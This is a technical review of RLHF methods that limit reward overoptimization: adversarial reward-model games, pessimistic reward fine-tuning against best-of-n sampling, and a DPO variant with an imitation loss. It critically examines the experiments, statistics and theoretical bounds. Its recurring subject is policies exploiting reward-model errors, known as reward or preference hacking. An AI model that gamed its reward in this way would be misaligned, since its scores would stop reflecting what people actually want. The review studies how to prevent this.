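The reward model is trained to separate golden answers from samples, but it is then used to rank samples against each other. If every golden answer has a stylistic habit that no sample has, recognising that habit lowers the training loss but does not help rank the samples. The game can therefore improve the policy only through traits that some of the policy's own responses already have.

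### The data and the golden answers

The experiments use Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which each prompt is a conversation with two possible replies and a label showing which one an annotator chose. After cleaning, it has about 86,000 training prompts, divided almost equally between helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers used 20,000 of these prompts, with their human comparisons, for the reward model. They used the other 66,000 for the policy, without the comparisons, but kept 10,000 of those comparisons to validate the reward models. The test set has another 4,700 prompts.

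OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote most of the golden answers by responding to the reward model's 20,000 prompts. The researchers assumed that its answers were good enough to serve as golden answers for 7-billion-parameter policies. Many of the prompts were attempts to provoke harmful replies, and about 5,000 calls failed because they broke OpenAI's content rules. For each of those, the researchers picked a refusal at random from a few they had written. When GPT-4 refused without explanation, they asked it "why?" to get a fuller answer. For another 1,700 prompts that still had no reply, they used the better of the dataset's two original responses.

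If the failed calls were all for different prompts, about a quarter of the golden answers came from that short list of refusals. Every refusal apologises and mentions "potentially harmful content", so a reward model could learn to favour this wording without learning much about which requests deserve a refusal. The separate prompt sets at least prevent it from memorising golden answers to the policy's training prompts.

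The two starting policies were Alpaca and Alpaca2. Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B to follow instructions. The authors made Alpaca2 by fine-tuning the newer LLaMA-2-7B with the same training data and settings.

### Accuracy of the reward model

The reward models had to predict the annotators' choices on the test set. *Calibration error* is the average difference between the predicted probability of a choice and how often annotators made that choice, so an error of 0.03 means the predicted probabilities were off by about three percentage points on average.

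| Reward model | Samples paired with golden answers | Test accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 63.04% | 0.019 |
| Round 1 | Alpaca | 66.73% | 0.033 |
| Round 2 | Alpaca after one round | 67.07% | 0.025 |
| Round 3 | Alpaca after two rounds | 67.56% | 0.031 |
| Round 1, other policy | Alpaca2 | 67.05% | 0.037 |
| Ordinary, all 86,000 prompts | none | 72.34% | 0.010 |

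The golden pairs made the reward model better at predicting human judgements, even though no human had judged any of those pairs. Training the ordinary reward model for longer on the same human comparisons raised its accuracy only to 63.53%, so extra training does not explain the gain. The first round closed 40% of the gap to the reward model that had comparisons for all 86,000 prompts, and three rounds closed just under half of it.

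Calibration got worse, possibly because the golden answer wins every one of its pairs, which could make the reward model overconfident. However, these pairs may not be the main cause, because the ordinary reward model with extra training had an even higher calibration error, 0.041, without them.

Round 1 produced 3.7 of the 4.5 percentage points gained, before the policy had responded to the new reward model. Rounds 2 and 3 together added only 0.8 points, which could be noise, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points with 4,700 test pairs. Validation accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 65.97% to 66.74%, which makes a small real improvement more likely.

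Even if the improvement is real, the game may not have caused it. When the researchers used Alpaca2's samples in place of Alpaca's, a single round gave 67.05% accuracy, almost exactly what Alpaca reached in round 2. The validation accuracies were also close, at 66.30% and 66.26%. Alpaca2 had not trained against any reward model. Its samples may have been slightly better than Alpaca's and therefore harder to tell from golden answers, so any source of somewhat better samples might have raised accuracy as much as the second round did.

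### Quality of the policy's responses

The researchers trained two more reward models solely to test the policies. They trained the first on the whole Helpful and Harmless training set and two other preference datasets, and the second on the Helpful and Harmless set alone. Both therefore share training data with the reward models used in the game. Each cell in the table shows the policy's average test score after one round, first with the ordinary reward model and then with the adversarial one.

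| Starting policy | Method | First test model | Second test model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (1.246 and 0.922 at the start) | Rejection sampling | 1.546 → 1.610 | 1.204 → 1.251 |
| | RRHF | 1.719 → 1.988 | 1.338 → 1.543 |
| | DPO | 2.345 → 2.614 | 1.842 → 1.916 |
| Alpaca2 (1.272 and 0.989 at the start) | Rejection sampling | 1.582 → 1.623 | 1.231 → 1.267 |
| | RRHF | 2.201 → 2.302 | 1.746 → 1.813 |
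| | DPO | 2.445 → 2.633 | 1.921 → 2.085 |

The adversarial reward model did better in all twelve comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the score differences into preference probabilities, which are easier to judge. For Alpaca with DPO, the difference of 0.269 on the first test model gives the adversarial policy an expected win rate of about 57%, and the difference of 0.074 on the second gives about 52%. For Alpaca2 with DPO, the expected win rate is about 54 or 55% on both test models. The training method mattered more. Switching from rejection sampling to DPO with the ordinary reward model raised Alpaca's first test score by 0.8, about three times the largest gain from the adversarial reward model.

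The paper also reports how often each trained version of Alpaca2 beat the starting model, counting a tie as half a win. The rate was higher with the adversarial reward model than with the ordinary one: 58% versus 57% for rejection sampling, 80% versus 75.5% for RRHF, and 77.5% versus 76% for DPO. The paper lists the loss rate corresponding to 75.5% as 23.5%, but the two should sum to 100%, so one of them must be wrong. All the rates are multiples of half a point, which is consistent with their coming from the 100 prompts that human annotators judged. With 100 prompts, a rate near 76% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the differences for DPO and rejection sampling could easily be chance.

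*Adversarial Preference Optimization* reports that human annotators and GPT-4 both preferred the adversarial version of Alpaca2 when comparing the two versions directly. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, which guards against a bias towards whichever response comes first. But it may still have favoured its own writing style, which the golden answers would have encouraged in the adversarial policy. The human judgements are therefore more informative, despite the small number of prompts.

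### How much of the gain comes from repeated play

Every result in the second table comes from a single round, in which the reward model trained on samples from a starting model and the policy then trained once on the reward model's scores. The reward model never trained on samples from the resulting policy. DPO and RRHF had no further rounds, so their gains show that golden pairs make a better initial reward model, but not that updating the reward model keeps it accurate as the policy changes, which is the purpose of the game.

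The RRHF runs also cast doubt on whether a reward model must be fitted closely to one policy to give the gains in the table. According to the published results, Alpaca was trained with the reward model that had been trained on Alpaca2's samples, and Alpaca2 with the one trained on Alpaca's. If those labels are correct, Alpaca gained 0.269 on the first test model from a reward model that was not trained on any of its responses, the same gain as with DPO, where the reward model was trained on them. The source of the samples may still matter, because the two starting policies were trained on the same instruction data and probably produce similar responses.

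Only the rejection-sampling experiment with Alpaca went further. Over three rounds, the adversarially trained policy's lead over the ordinary one grew, and the researchers conclude that the gains accumulate. This is the paper's best evidence for repeated play, but there is another possible explanation. The ordinary policy used the same weaker reward model in all three rounds. A more accurate reward model picks better responses in every round, so the adversarially trained policy's lead would probably have grown even if its reward model had not been updated after round 1. The paper does not include the run needed to test this, in which a third policy trains for three rounds with the round-1 adversarial reward model frozen. If that policy fell behind the one whose reward model kept changing, the difference would measure the benefit of continued updates.

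The experiment also optimized the policy only lightly against the reward model. If fine-tuning reproduced the selection exactly, one round of picking the best of four responses would move the policy by a KL divergence of about 0.64. Three rounds with a fixed reward model would be equivalent to best-of-64 sampling, which has a divergence of about 3.2, compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,000. The learning rate also fell to less than a fifth of its initial value by the third round, which further limited how far the policy moved. Overoptimization is most severe after much longer training, and these three rounds give little indication of whether the method would prevent it then.

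### What the golden answers contribute

The golden loss would by itself lead the policy to imitate GPT-4. Suppose that a reward model had unlimited data, could represent any scores, and trained only on pairs of one golden answer and one sample. The scores that minimise its loss are

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{gold}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{gold}}$ is the source of the golden answers, here GPT-4, and $c(x)$ is any constant for the prompt. A response scores highly if GPT-4 is much more likely to give it than the current policy is, whether or not people would like it. Now let the policy train on this reward with the usual KL penalty, measured from the current policy and with $\beta = 1$. By the exact solution for that objective, the new policy is proportional to

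$$\pi(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)} \;\propto\; \pi(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{gold}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)} = \pi_{\mathrm{gold}}(y\mid x)$$

In this idealised case, a single round turns the policy into a copy of GPT-4. With a smaller $\beta$, the policy would overshoot and favour the responses most distinctive of GPT-4.

The actual reward model differs because the preference loss has ten times the weight in the example settings. The researchers judged that a version without that loss agreed with the annotators too rarely to be used for training a policy. But the derivation shows that the golden pairs add information about how a stronger model answers. The ordinary reward model lacked that information, so comparing the two reward models tests the extra data and the adversarial method together.

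The paper's abstract states that the reward model adapts "without any additional annotation". This is accurate for the later rounds, which reuse the same golden answers with new samples and need no new judgements, but it is misleading about the total cost, because the method needs 20,000 golden answers that ordinary training does not. The paper notes that golden answers cost much more to collect than comparisons. They were cheap here because GPT-4 wrote them, but a developer whose policy is already as good as any available model would have to pay experts to write them.

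The researchers also checked whether fine-tuning directly on the golden answers works as well. This raised Alpaca's scores from 1.246 to 2.179 on the first test model and from 0.922 to 1.670 on the second. DPO with the adversarial reward model reached 2.614 and 1.916, which led the researchers to suggest that the golden answers may be more useful in the game than for direct imitation. However, DPO with the ordinary reward model had already reached 2.345 and 1.842 without any golden answers. Much of the advantage over direct fine-tuning therefore comes from DPO, the human comparisons and the 66,000 extra prompts.

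The evidence for adversarial training is weaker with the other two methods, RRHF and rejection sampling. Alpaca trained with RRHF and the adversarial reward model scored 1.988 and 1.543 on the two test models, below direct fine-tuning on both, and one round of rejection sampling scored even lower. For Alpaca2, direct fine-tuning scored 2.310 and 1.696, while adversarial RRHF was slightly behind on the first test model, at 2.302, and ahead on the second, at 1.813. A developer with 20,000 golden answers who wasn't planning to use DPO would have done about as well, or better, by training the policy to imitate those answers.

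Developers usually do direct fine-tuning and then DPO, though, rather than choosing between them. The missing control is a policy that trains on the golden answers and then goes through DPO with the ordinary reward model. It would have the same golden answers, human comparisons and prompts as the adversarial version, but use the golden answers differently. Fine-tuning on the golden answers alone added 0.93 to Alpaca's first test score, and the adversarial reward model added 0.27 on top of DPO, so the simpler combination could plausibly match or beat adversarial training. If it did, developers would have no reason to retrain the reward model in rounds.

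Another fair comparison would use the 20,000 GPT-4 calls to judge pairs of the policy's own samples. Those judgements would provide new evidence about the responses the reward model has to rank, whereas golden pairs are labelled on the assumption that the policy's sample is worse. Jia's *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* combines a game with fresh judgements like these. The reward model must stay within a confidence set built from the preferences collected so far, and the algorithm keeps collecting new preferences on responses from the changing policy. This requires the extra labels that *Adversarial Preference Optimization* was meant to avoid, but the reward model can then be trained on cases where the policy wrote the better answer.

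## Fine-tuning the reward model against best-of-n sampling

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* needs golden answers, and developers must retrain its reward model every time the policy changes. Pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), from Xu and colleagues, avoids both requirements. Developers first fit an ordinary reward model to the human comparisons, then fine-tune it in a game against best-of-n sampling, which stands in for the policy. They train a real policy on the reward model's scores afterwards.

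### Why best-of-n sampling solves the policy's side

Finding the policy's best reply to a reward model normally means training a language model, and repeating that after every reward update would take far too much compute. PET avoids this by restricting the policy to best-of-n sampling from a fixed *base policy* with a fixed $n$, so the possible policies differ only in the reward model used for selection.

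Within this class, the best reply to a reward model $r$ is to select with $r$ itself. Suppose the base policy draws three summaries and $r$ scores them 0.3, 1.0 and 2.5. Selecting with $r$ picks the summary that scores 2.5. Selecting with another reward model picks one of the same three summaries, so its score under $r$ cannot exceed 2.5. The same holds for every possible draw, so no other reward model can achieve a higher average score under $r$.

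The inner maximum now has a known solution, and the min-max problem becomes a plain minimisation:

$$\min_{r}\ \Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{i\le n} r(x,y_i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,y')\big]\Big) + \mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the base policy's draws. Unlike Liu and colleagues' objective, this one has no KL penalty.

A small enough change in the scores does not change which response scores highest, unless two are tied for the highest score. The gradient of the maximum is therefore the gradient of the top response's score, and PET does not need to compute how the selection changes with the reward model.

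The objective is also convex in the scores, because both the maximum and the preference loss are convex. Only the reward model is trained, so training cannot cycle between policy and reward-model updates. However, a neural network's scores are a nonlinear function of its weights, so the objective may not be convex in the weights, and gradient descent can still stop short of the best solution.

### One iteration

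Each iteration starts with a batch of prompts, which in the main experiments are Reddit posts. The base policy writes 64 summaries of each post, and the current reward model picks the one it scores highest. The reference policy writes one summary of each post. The loss is the top score minus the reference summary's score, plus ten times the preference loss on a batch of human comparisons, which corresponds to $\eta = 0.1$. Minimising the score difference lowers the top score and raises the reference summary's score, while the preference loss pulls the reward model towards the human judgements.

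Suppose the top summary scores 3.0, the runner-up 2.6 and the reference summary 1.2, so the gap between the top summary and the reference is 1.8. After some updates, the top summary's score falls below 2.6, and the reward model starts lowering the runner-up's score instead. An overrated summary's score therefore falls only while it is the highest. In the earlier three-response example, the reward model lowered the score of *c* to 0 because the policy always answered *c*. Against best-of-n sampling, the score of *c* would fall until other responses usually outscored it, and the reward model would then almost stop lowering it.

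If the base policy and the reference policy were identical, the best of 64 summaries could never score below the average one, and the gap between them would reach its minimum of zero when all summaries had the same score. The game would mainly compress the scores by shrinking differences that the comparisons don't support. Supported differences would largely remain, because removing them raises the preference loss.

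In the experiments, the two policies share the same weights but differ in temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The base policy samples at 0.7 and the reference policy at 0.1, so the reference policy's summaries are nearly deterministic. The reward model can therefore also reduce the gap by favouring the kind of summary that the reference policy is most likely to produce.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model gently, in one pass with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-8}$. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, used a rate a hundred times higher to fit reward models in the pipeline that PET builds on. Xu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model predicted the human comparisons as well as the original did. If the minimisation were exact, no reward model that fits those comparisons equally well could have a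 smaller gap between its own best-of-64 choice and the reference summary.

### What the guarantee covers

Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling with the exact solution does nearly as well as any other best-of-n policy that the comparisons cover, if both use the same base policy and $n$. Their bound on the shortfall has the same form as the one in Liu and colleagues' theorem, but it is tighter because the objective has no KL term.

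The guarantee does not cover PPO, although the claim about the KL penalty is based on PPO experiments. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the conventional formula for a best-of-n policy's divergence from its base policy gives an upper limit, about 3.2 for $n = 64$. Without a KL penalty, the PPO policy trained on PET's reward model reached a divergence of 114 from the reference policy. For a 50-token summary, that is a little over 2 per token, so the trained policy typically gives each token it writes about ten times the probability the reference policy would.

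The proof is also incomplete, because it treats the chosen reward model as the least favourable one for the policy it selects. This is true at a saddle point but need not be true when the reward model moves first. Suppose nobody has compared two responses and the reference policy gives them equally often. The reward model minimises the gap by giving them equal rewards, and a selection rule that always broke the tie in favour of the worse response would do worse than the reference policy. Breaking ties at random avoids the problem in this case.

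### Best-of-n sampling on summaries

All policies and reward models in the experiments are versions of Pythia-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter language model. Huang and colleagues' pipeline supplies about 117,000 human-written summaries for the reference policy and 93,000 comparisons for the reward model. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a larger model from Alibaba, judged each policy's summaries against human ones. The reference policy's summaries won 25.6% of the time. The table shows the win rates for best-of-n sampling, with each PET reward model trained and tested with the same $n$.

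| Reward model | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| After PET | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

The paper's caption for these results must be mistaken in naming IMDB, a dataset of film reviews. The surrounding text describes summarization, IMDB has no human summaries to compare against, and the ordinary reward model's 32.0% appears again in the paper's summarization results.

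Every win rate against human summaries in the paper is a multiple of 0.2 points, which suggests that the test used 500 posts. If so, the standard error is about 2.2 points for a rate near 40% and about 3 points for the difference between two such rates. The gains at $n = 16$ and $n = 64$ would then be hard to attribute to chance, so PET probably does improve the selection, although the gain of 2.6 points at $n = 128$ could easily be noise.

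However, these results do not show that PET prevents overoptimization. The ordinary reward model's win rate was still rising at $n = 128$, so selection had not yet started to do harm. That rise is also why PET's lead was smallest at $n = 128$.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a different kind of pessimism in *From Curiosity to Caution*, using school mathematics problems with known answers and $n$ up to 512. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses. They then subtracted the network's prediction error from the reward, because the network predicts badly on unusual responses. With the ordinary reward, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $n = 512$. With the adjusted reward, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%.

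The reward contributed little to that result. Selecting the response with the smallest prediction error, and ignoring the reward, still gave 80.3% at $n = 512$. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, this rule ended at 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the combined score and 1.7% for the ordinary reward. A pessimistic method can therefore look successful mainly because it picks typical answers. PET prefers near-deterministic summaries, so the same question applies to it. Comparing PET with a rule that keeps the most probable of the 64 summaries could help answer it.

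### PPO with and without the penalty

The table gives the full results of the PPO experiment described earlier, in which the KL penalty had a weight of 0.05.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | Divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| After PET | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| After PET | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

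Without the penalty, PPO on the ordinary reward model made the policy far worse than at the start, while PPO on PET's reward model improved it by 15 points. This difference is much too large to be noise, so PET prevents the collapse. PET is only slightly ahead of ordinary PPO with a penalty, at 41.4% against 40.5% averaged over two random seeds.

Direct comparisons between policies are more favourable to PET. The same judge preferred summaries from the unpenalised PET policy to those of each alternative at these rates:

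| Compared with | PET's win rate |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 72.0% |
| Best-of-n with the ordinary reward model | 61.6% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 57.2% |
| DPO | 50.1% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 58.4% |
| χPO, a variant of DPO with a different divergence penalty | 52.8% |

The 57.2% against penalised PPO was the same with both seeds and is good evidence that this judge prefers PET's summaries. But PET only tied with DPO, which had done slightly worse than penalised PPO against the human summaries, so the ranking of methods depends on what the judge compares them with. DPO is simpler to run, so on this evidence a developer would need some other reason to choose PET over DPO.

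These win rates come from one judge and one small model size, so they are limited evidence about other settings, and only differences within one setup are informative. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4 as the judge, and reported win rates of 57.3% for PPO and 61.2% for DPO on the same summarization task. Even the fine-tuned starting model won 48.5%, more than any policy in the PET experiments.

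### Film reviews

In the IMDB experiment, the policy must write a positive continuation of a film review's opening. The gold reward is the probability that the continuation is positive, as estimated by the same model that labelled the comparisons. To make the task harder, Xu and colleagues used about a quarter of the data from the original DPO experiments.

PPO on PET's reward model scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO, 91.8 for penalised PPO and 89.6 for the reference policy. This is PET's most impressive result, but it comes from one seed. The reported mean over two seeds is 96.1 with a standard error of 2.2, which implies that the other seed scored about 93.9. DPO scored 95.0 on both seeds, so PET scored higher than DPO on one seed and lower on the other.

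The metric also measures only sentiment. A policy that filled its reviews with repetitive praise could score close to 100, and a KL penalty normally limits this kind of damage. The IMDB scores are therefore not enough to determine whether the penalty is safe to drop.

### Is the KL penalty unnecessary?

A later version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, is subtitled "KL Regularization is Not Necessary". Xu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty discourages policies far from the reference policy as though they were all risky, when some are good. Their policy trained without the penalty is one example. Adding the penalty lowered its win rate by 4.8 points, which they interpret as too much caution.

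That drop is only about one and a half standard errors if the test had 500 posts. It also comes from a single penalty weight, 0.05, which may suit the ordinary reward model but be too strong for PET's. If so, a lighter penalty could have matched or beaten both results. The experiment supports the claim that PPO can work without a penalty on this task, but not that the best penalty is zero.

Work on other cautious reward models found a small KL penalty useful. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combined the scores of several reward models conservatively. Without a KL penalty, this reduced overoptimization in PPO but did not eliminate it. A penalty weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance, while a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) also concludes that KL penalties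 and more robust reward models complement each other.

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence in favour of Xu and colleagues. Its method updates the reward model throughout policy training. The policy is trained to beat a moving average of its own earlier versions, and the reward model is trained to lower the predicted chance that it does, while staying close to the original reward model's predictions on the comparison data. With a KL weight of $10^{-5}$, the resulting policies kept their quality over 20,000 training steps on Reddit summaries. DPO and REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, both deteriorated badly at that weight. DPO did best at a weight of 1 and REINFORCE at 0.1.

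The researchers also tested 8-billion-parameter models on helpfulness, so the effect is not confined to very small models. However, the judge's instructions favoured their method on summaries. They told the judge, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to prefer "very short and high quality summaries", and the competing methods often wrote summaries that were too long. On helpfulness, where the instructions did not mention length, a Nash method without pessimism did about as well as theirs until they asked the judge to value conciseness.

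The later version of the PET paper reports that the ordinary reward model favoured long responses and that PET removed most of this bias, which may also explain part of PET's success. If PPO mostly exploits a few general errors like this one, and those errors already appear among the top-scoring samples, correcting them there also corrects them elsewhere. That would help to explain how fine-tuning against 64 samples could protect a policy that later moved so far from the base policy. Errors that appear only in responses the base policy almost never writes would remain.

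PET freezes its reward model before PPO begins, so nothing would correct such errors if a longer run exposed them. Xu and colleagues trained for only one pass, and the unpenalised policy had already moved far beyond what best-of-64 sampling could reach. Gupta and colleagues' reward model keeps changing with the policy, so their 20,000 steps are stronger evidence about long training than PET's single pass, but they kept a small KL penalty. PET still needs a much longer PPO run at several penalty weights, including zero.

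## Replacing the game with a single loss on the policy

PET turns the game into a minimisation by restricting the policy to best-of-n sampling, with no KL term. Liu and colleagues don't need that restriction because they use a KL penalty, which gives the policy's best response an exact formula. They invert this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, which lets them remove the reward model. The resulting objective, which they call Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), is the DPO loss plus an imitation loss. The imitation loss adds almost no computation because it uses log-probabilities already computed for the DPO loss.

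### The derivation

The starting point is the objective given earlier, in which the policy moves first:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r}\ \Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r(x,y')] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big) + \mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}$$

The formula for the policy's best reply cannot be used yet, because the reward model changes with every candidate policy. Liu and colleagues therefore reverse the order to $\min_r \max_\pi$. The policy now moves second, which is generally an advantage, so the reversal can raise the value of the game. But the two values are equal under certain conditions on the reward models, by a theorem Ky Fan proved in 1953. Because the KL penalty also makes the policy's best reply unique, under these conditions the best reply to the reward model that solves the reversed game also solves the original game.

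For a fixed reward model, the inner maximisation is the ordinary RLHF problem, with the solution

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)}, \qquad Z_r(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms shows that $r(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals $\beta\log Z_r(x)$ for every response. The policy's average score minus its KL penalty is therefore also $\beta\log Z_r(x)$, and the objective becomes

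$$\min_{r}\ \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x) - r(x,y')\big] + \mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}$$

Nobody can compute $Z_r$ for a language model, because it sums over every possible text. The final step eliminates it by writing the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_r(x)$$

With this substitution, the expression in square brackets becomes $-\beta\log(\pi_r(y'\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x))$. The preference loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so $Z_r$ cancels there too and leaves the DPO loss. The reference policy is fixed and contributes only a constant to the first term, so the result is

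$$\min_{\pi}\ \Big\{\eta\beta\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big]}_{\text{imitation loss}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)\Big\}$$

Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses from the comparisons as the baseline, so the imitation loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on those responses. Earlier methods such as DPO-Positive had already added a similar term to stop DPO from making preferred responses less likely. The derivation gives a theoretical reason for adding this term.

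### What the imitation loss changes

Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three responses whose true rewards are 1 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 0 for *c*. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The data contain a single comparison, in which *a* beat *b*, so the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss is lowest when $\pi(b) = 0$, regardless of how the remaining probability is split between *a* and *c*. A policy that chooses *a* and *c* with equal probability therefore minimizes the loss, even though *c* is the worst response. At $\beta = 0.1$, this policy corresponds to a reward model that scores *c* only 0.15 points above *a*.

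RPO adds $-\eta\beta\log\pi(a)$, which is lowest at $\pi(a) = 1$. With any positive weight, this term removes *c* completely, because keeping *c* does not lower the loss on the comparison.

The policy is less extreme when people's preferences are mixed. Suppose people preferred *a* to *b* in seven comparisons out of ten, the reference policy gives *a* and *b* equal probability, and $\beta = 1$. The preferred response is then *a* seven times and *b* three times, so both losses are lowest when the policy answers *a* with probability 0.7 and *b* with probability 0.3. The policy still gives *c* zero probability, which would require a score of minus infinity. The theory assumes bounded scores, but the final loss does not enforce the bound.

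In a neural network, the imitation loss also changes the direction of the updates. For each comparison, DPO increases the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and $\beta$ only changes the size of that update. Both probabilities can fall, as long as that of the rejected response falls faster. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the comparison. The imitation loss counteracts this by raising the preferred response's probability directly.

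### The Zephyr experiments

Liu and colleagues followed the training recipes of two public Zephyr chat models, both with about 7 billion parameters. One starts from Mistral and uses preference data for about 60,000 prompts. The other starts from Google's Gemma and uses a much smaller mixture of public preference data. GPT-4 judged all three tests in the table. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures the win rate against a version of GPT-4. The win rates here are corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers.

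| Test | Mistral: start | Mistral: DPO | Mistral: RPO | Gemma: start | Gemma: DPO | Gemma: RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the starting model | | 77.3% | 79.0% | | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| MT-Bench | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 7.19% | 21.15% | 23.28% | 8.35% | 15.36% | 15.51% |

RPO beat DPO on every test, but mostly by small margins. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56% of the time with Mistral and 54% with Gemma. Each rate comes from 150 prompts and has a standard error of up to 4 points, so either result could be due to chance. The official Mistral-based Zephyr, which was also trained with DPO, scored 13.20% on AlpacaEval, 8 points below Liu and colleagues' own DPO run. Other details of training therefore mattered more than the imitation loss.

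Another experiment with Gemma averaged the imitation loss over the tokens in each response. RPO solved 49.9% of grade-school maths problems, compared with 45.3% for DPO and 45.4% for the starting model. RPO and DPO tied at 54.2% on a basic programming test, and DPO scored 0.2 points higher on the harder set of science questions.

Liu and colleagues report that preferred responses kept a higher probability under RPO than under DPO, where their probability fell throughout training. They present this as evidence that RPO reduces overoptimization. However, RPO directly trains the policy to keep that probability high, so it would probably stay high even if the policy still exploited reward errors. Measuring a gold reward over a long run would be a better test. It would also help to compare RPO with a policy fine-tuned on the preferred responses and then trained with DPO, since ordinary imitation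 might explain the gains.

The paper is unclear about the weight on the imitation loss, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to check it in the released code. The paper gives $\eta$ as 0.005, and its formula multiplies $\eta$ by $\beta$. But its table of settings lists 0.01 and 0.05 as "eta", and these may be the values of $\beta$. For a response with a log-probability of −300, a total weight of 0.005 would add 1.5 to the loss, about twice the initial DPO loss of 0.69. If that weight were also multiplied by a $\beta$ of 0.01, it would add only 0.015.

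### How large the guarantee is

Liu and colleagues' guarantee, outlined earlier, compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any policy $\pi$ that the data cover. It assumes that the true reward is one of the available reward models and that all scores lie between 0 and $R$. If $\eta$ and $\beta$ shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

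$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\left[\frac{\sqrt6}{4}\,(1+e^{R})^2\,\big(C(\pi)^2+1\big)\sqrt{\log\frac{\mathcal N}{\delta}} \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

The shortfall is the true reward of $\pi$ minus that of $\hat\pi$. The *covering number* $\mathcal N$ measures how varied the reward models are. It is the fewest representatives needed for every model to be very close to one of them.

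With a score range of 5 and 100,000 comparisons, $(1+e^5)^2$ is about 22,300 and $\sqrt N$ is about 316, so the bound exceeds 43 before counting the coverage and complexity factors. The true shortfall cannot exceed 5, so the bound is uninformative for these values.

Part of the excess comes from a loose step in the proof. The smallest slope of the sigmoid between −5 and 5 is about 0.0066, but the proof uses a lower bound of 0.000045. Using the exact slope would reduce the figure of 43 to about 0.29. Even then, with $C = 1$, the complete bound would exceed 5 once $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)$ passed about 74. At the precision the theorem requires, each adjustable parameter typically adds between 18 and 20 to that logarithm, so a reward model with five parameters would be enough to make the bound uninformative.

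The theorem therefore helps explain the design but cannot guarantee the result of any practical training run. Liu and colleagues themselves chose $\eta$ by comparing results on held-out data.

They also extend the guarantee to new prompts. The bound grows with the largest ratio between a prompt's probability at test time and its probability in training. To argue that this ratio is bounded for their benchmarks, they plot two dimensions of the prompts' 1,536-dimensional embeddings and show that the training and test points overlap. This is weak evidence, because prompts can overlap in two dimensions and still differ greatly in the others.

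### When exchanging the order fails

Exchanging the min and max requires the set of reward models to be compact (roughly, closed and bounded). It also requires a form of convexity. For any two reward models, the set must contain a third that makes the objective no higher than the average of its values under the two, for every policy. This holds if the set also contains the average of any two of its reward models, as with linear models on fixed features.

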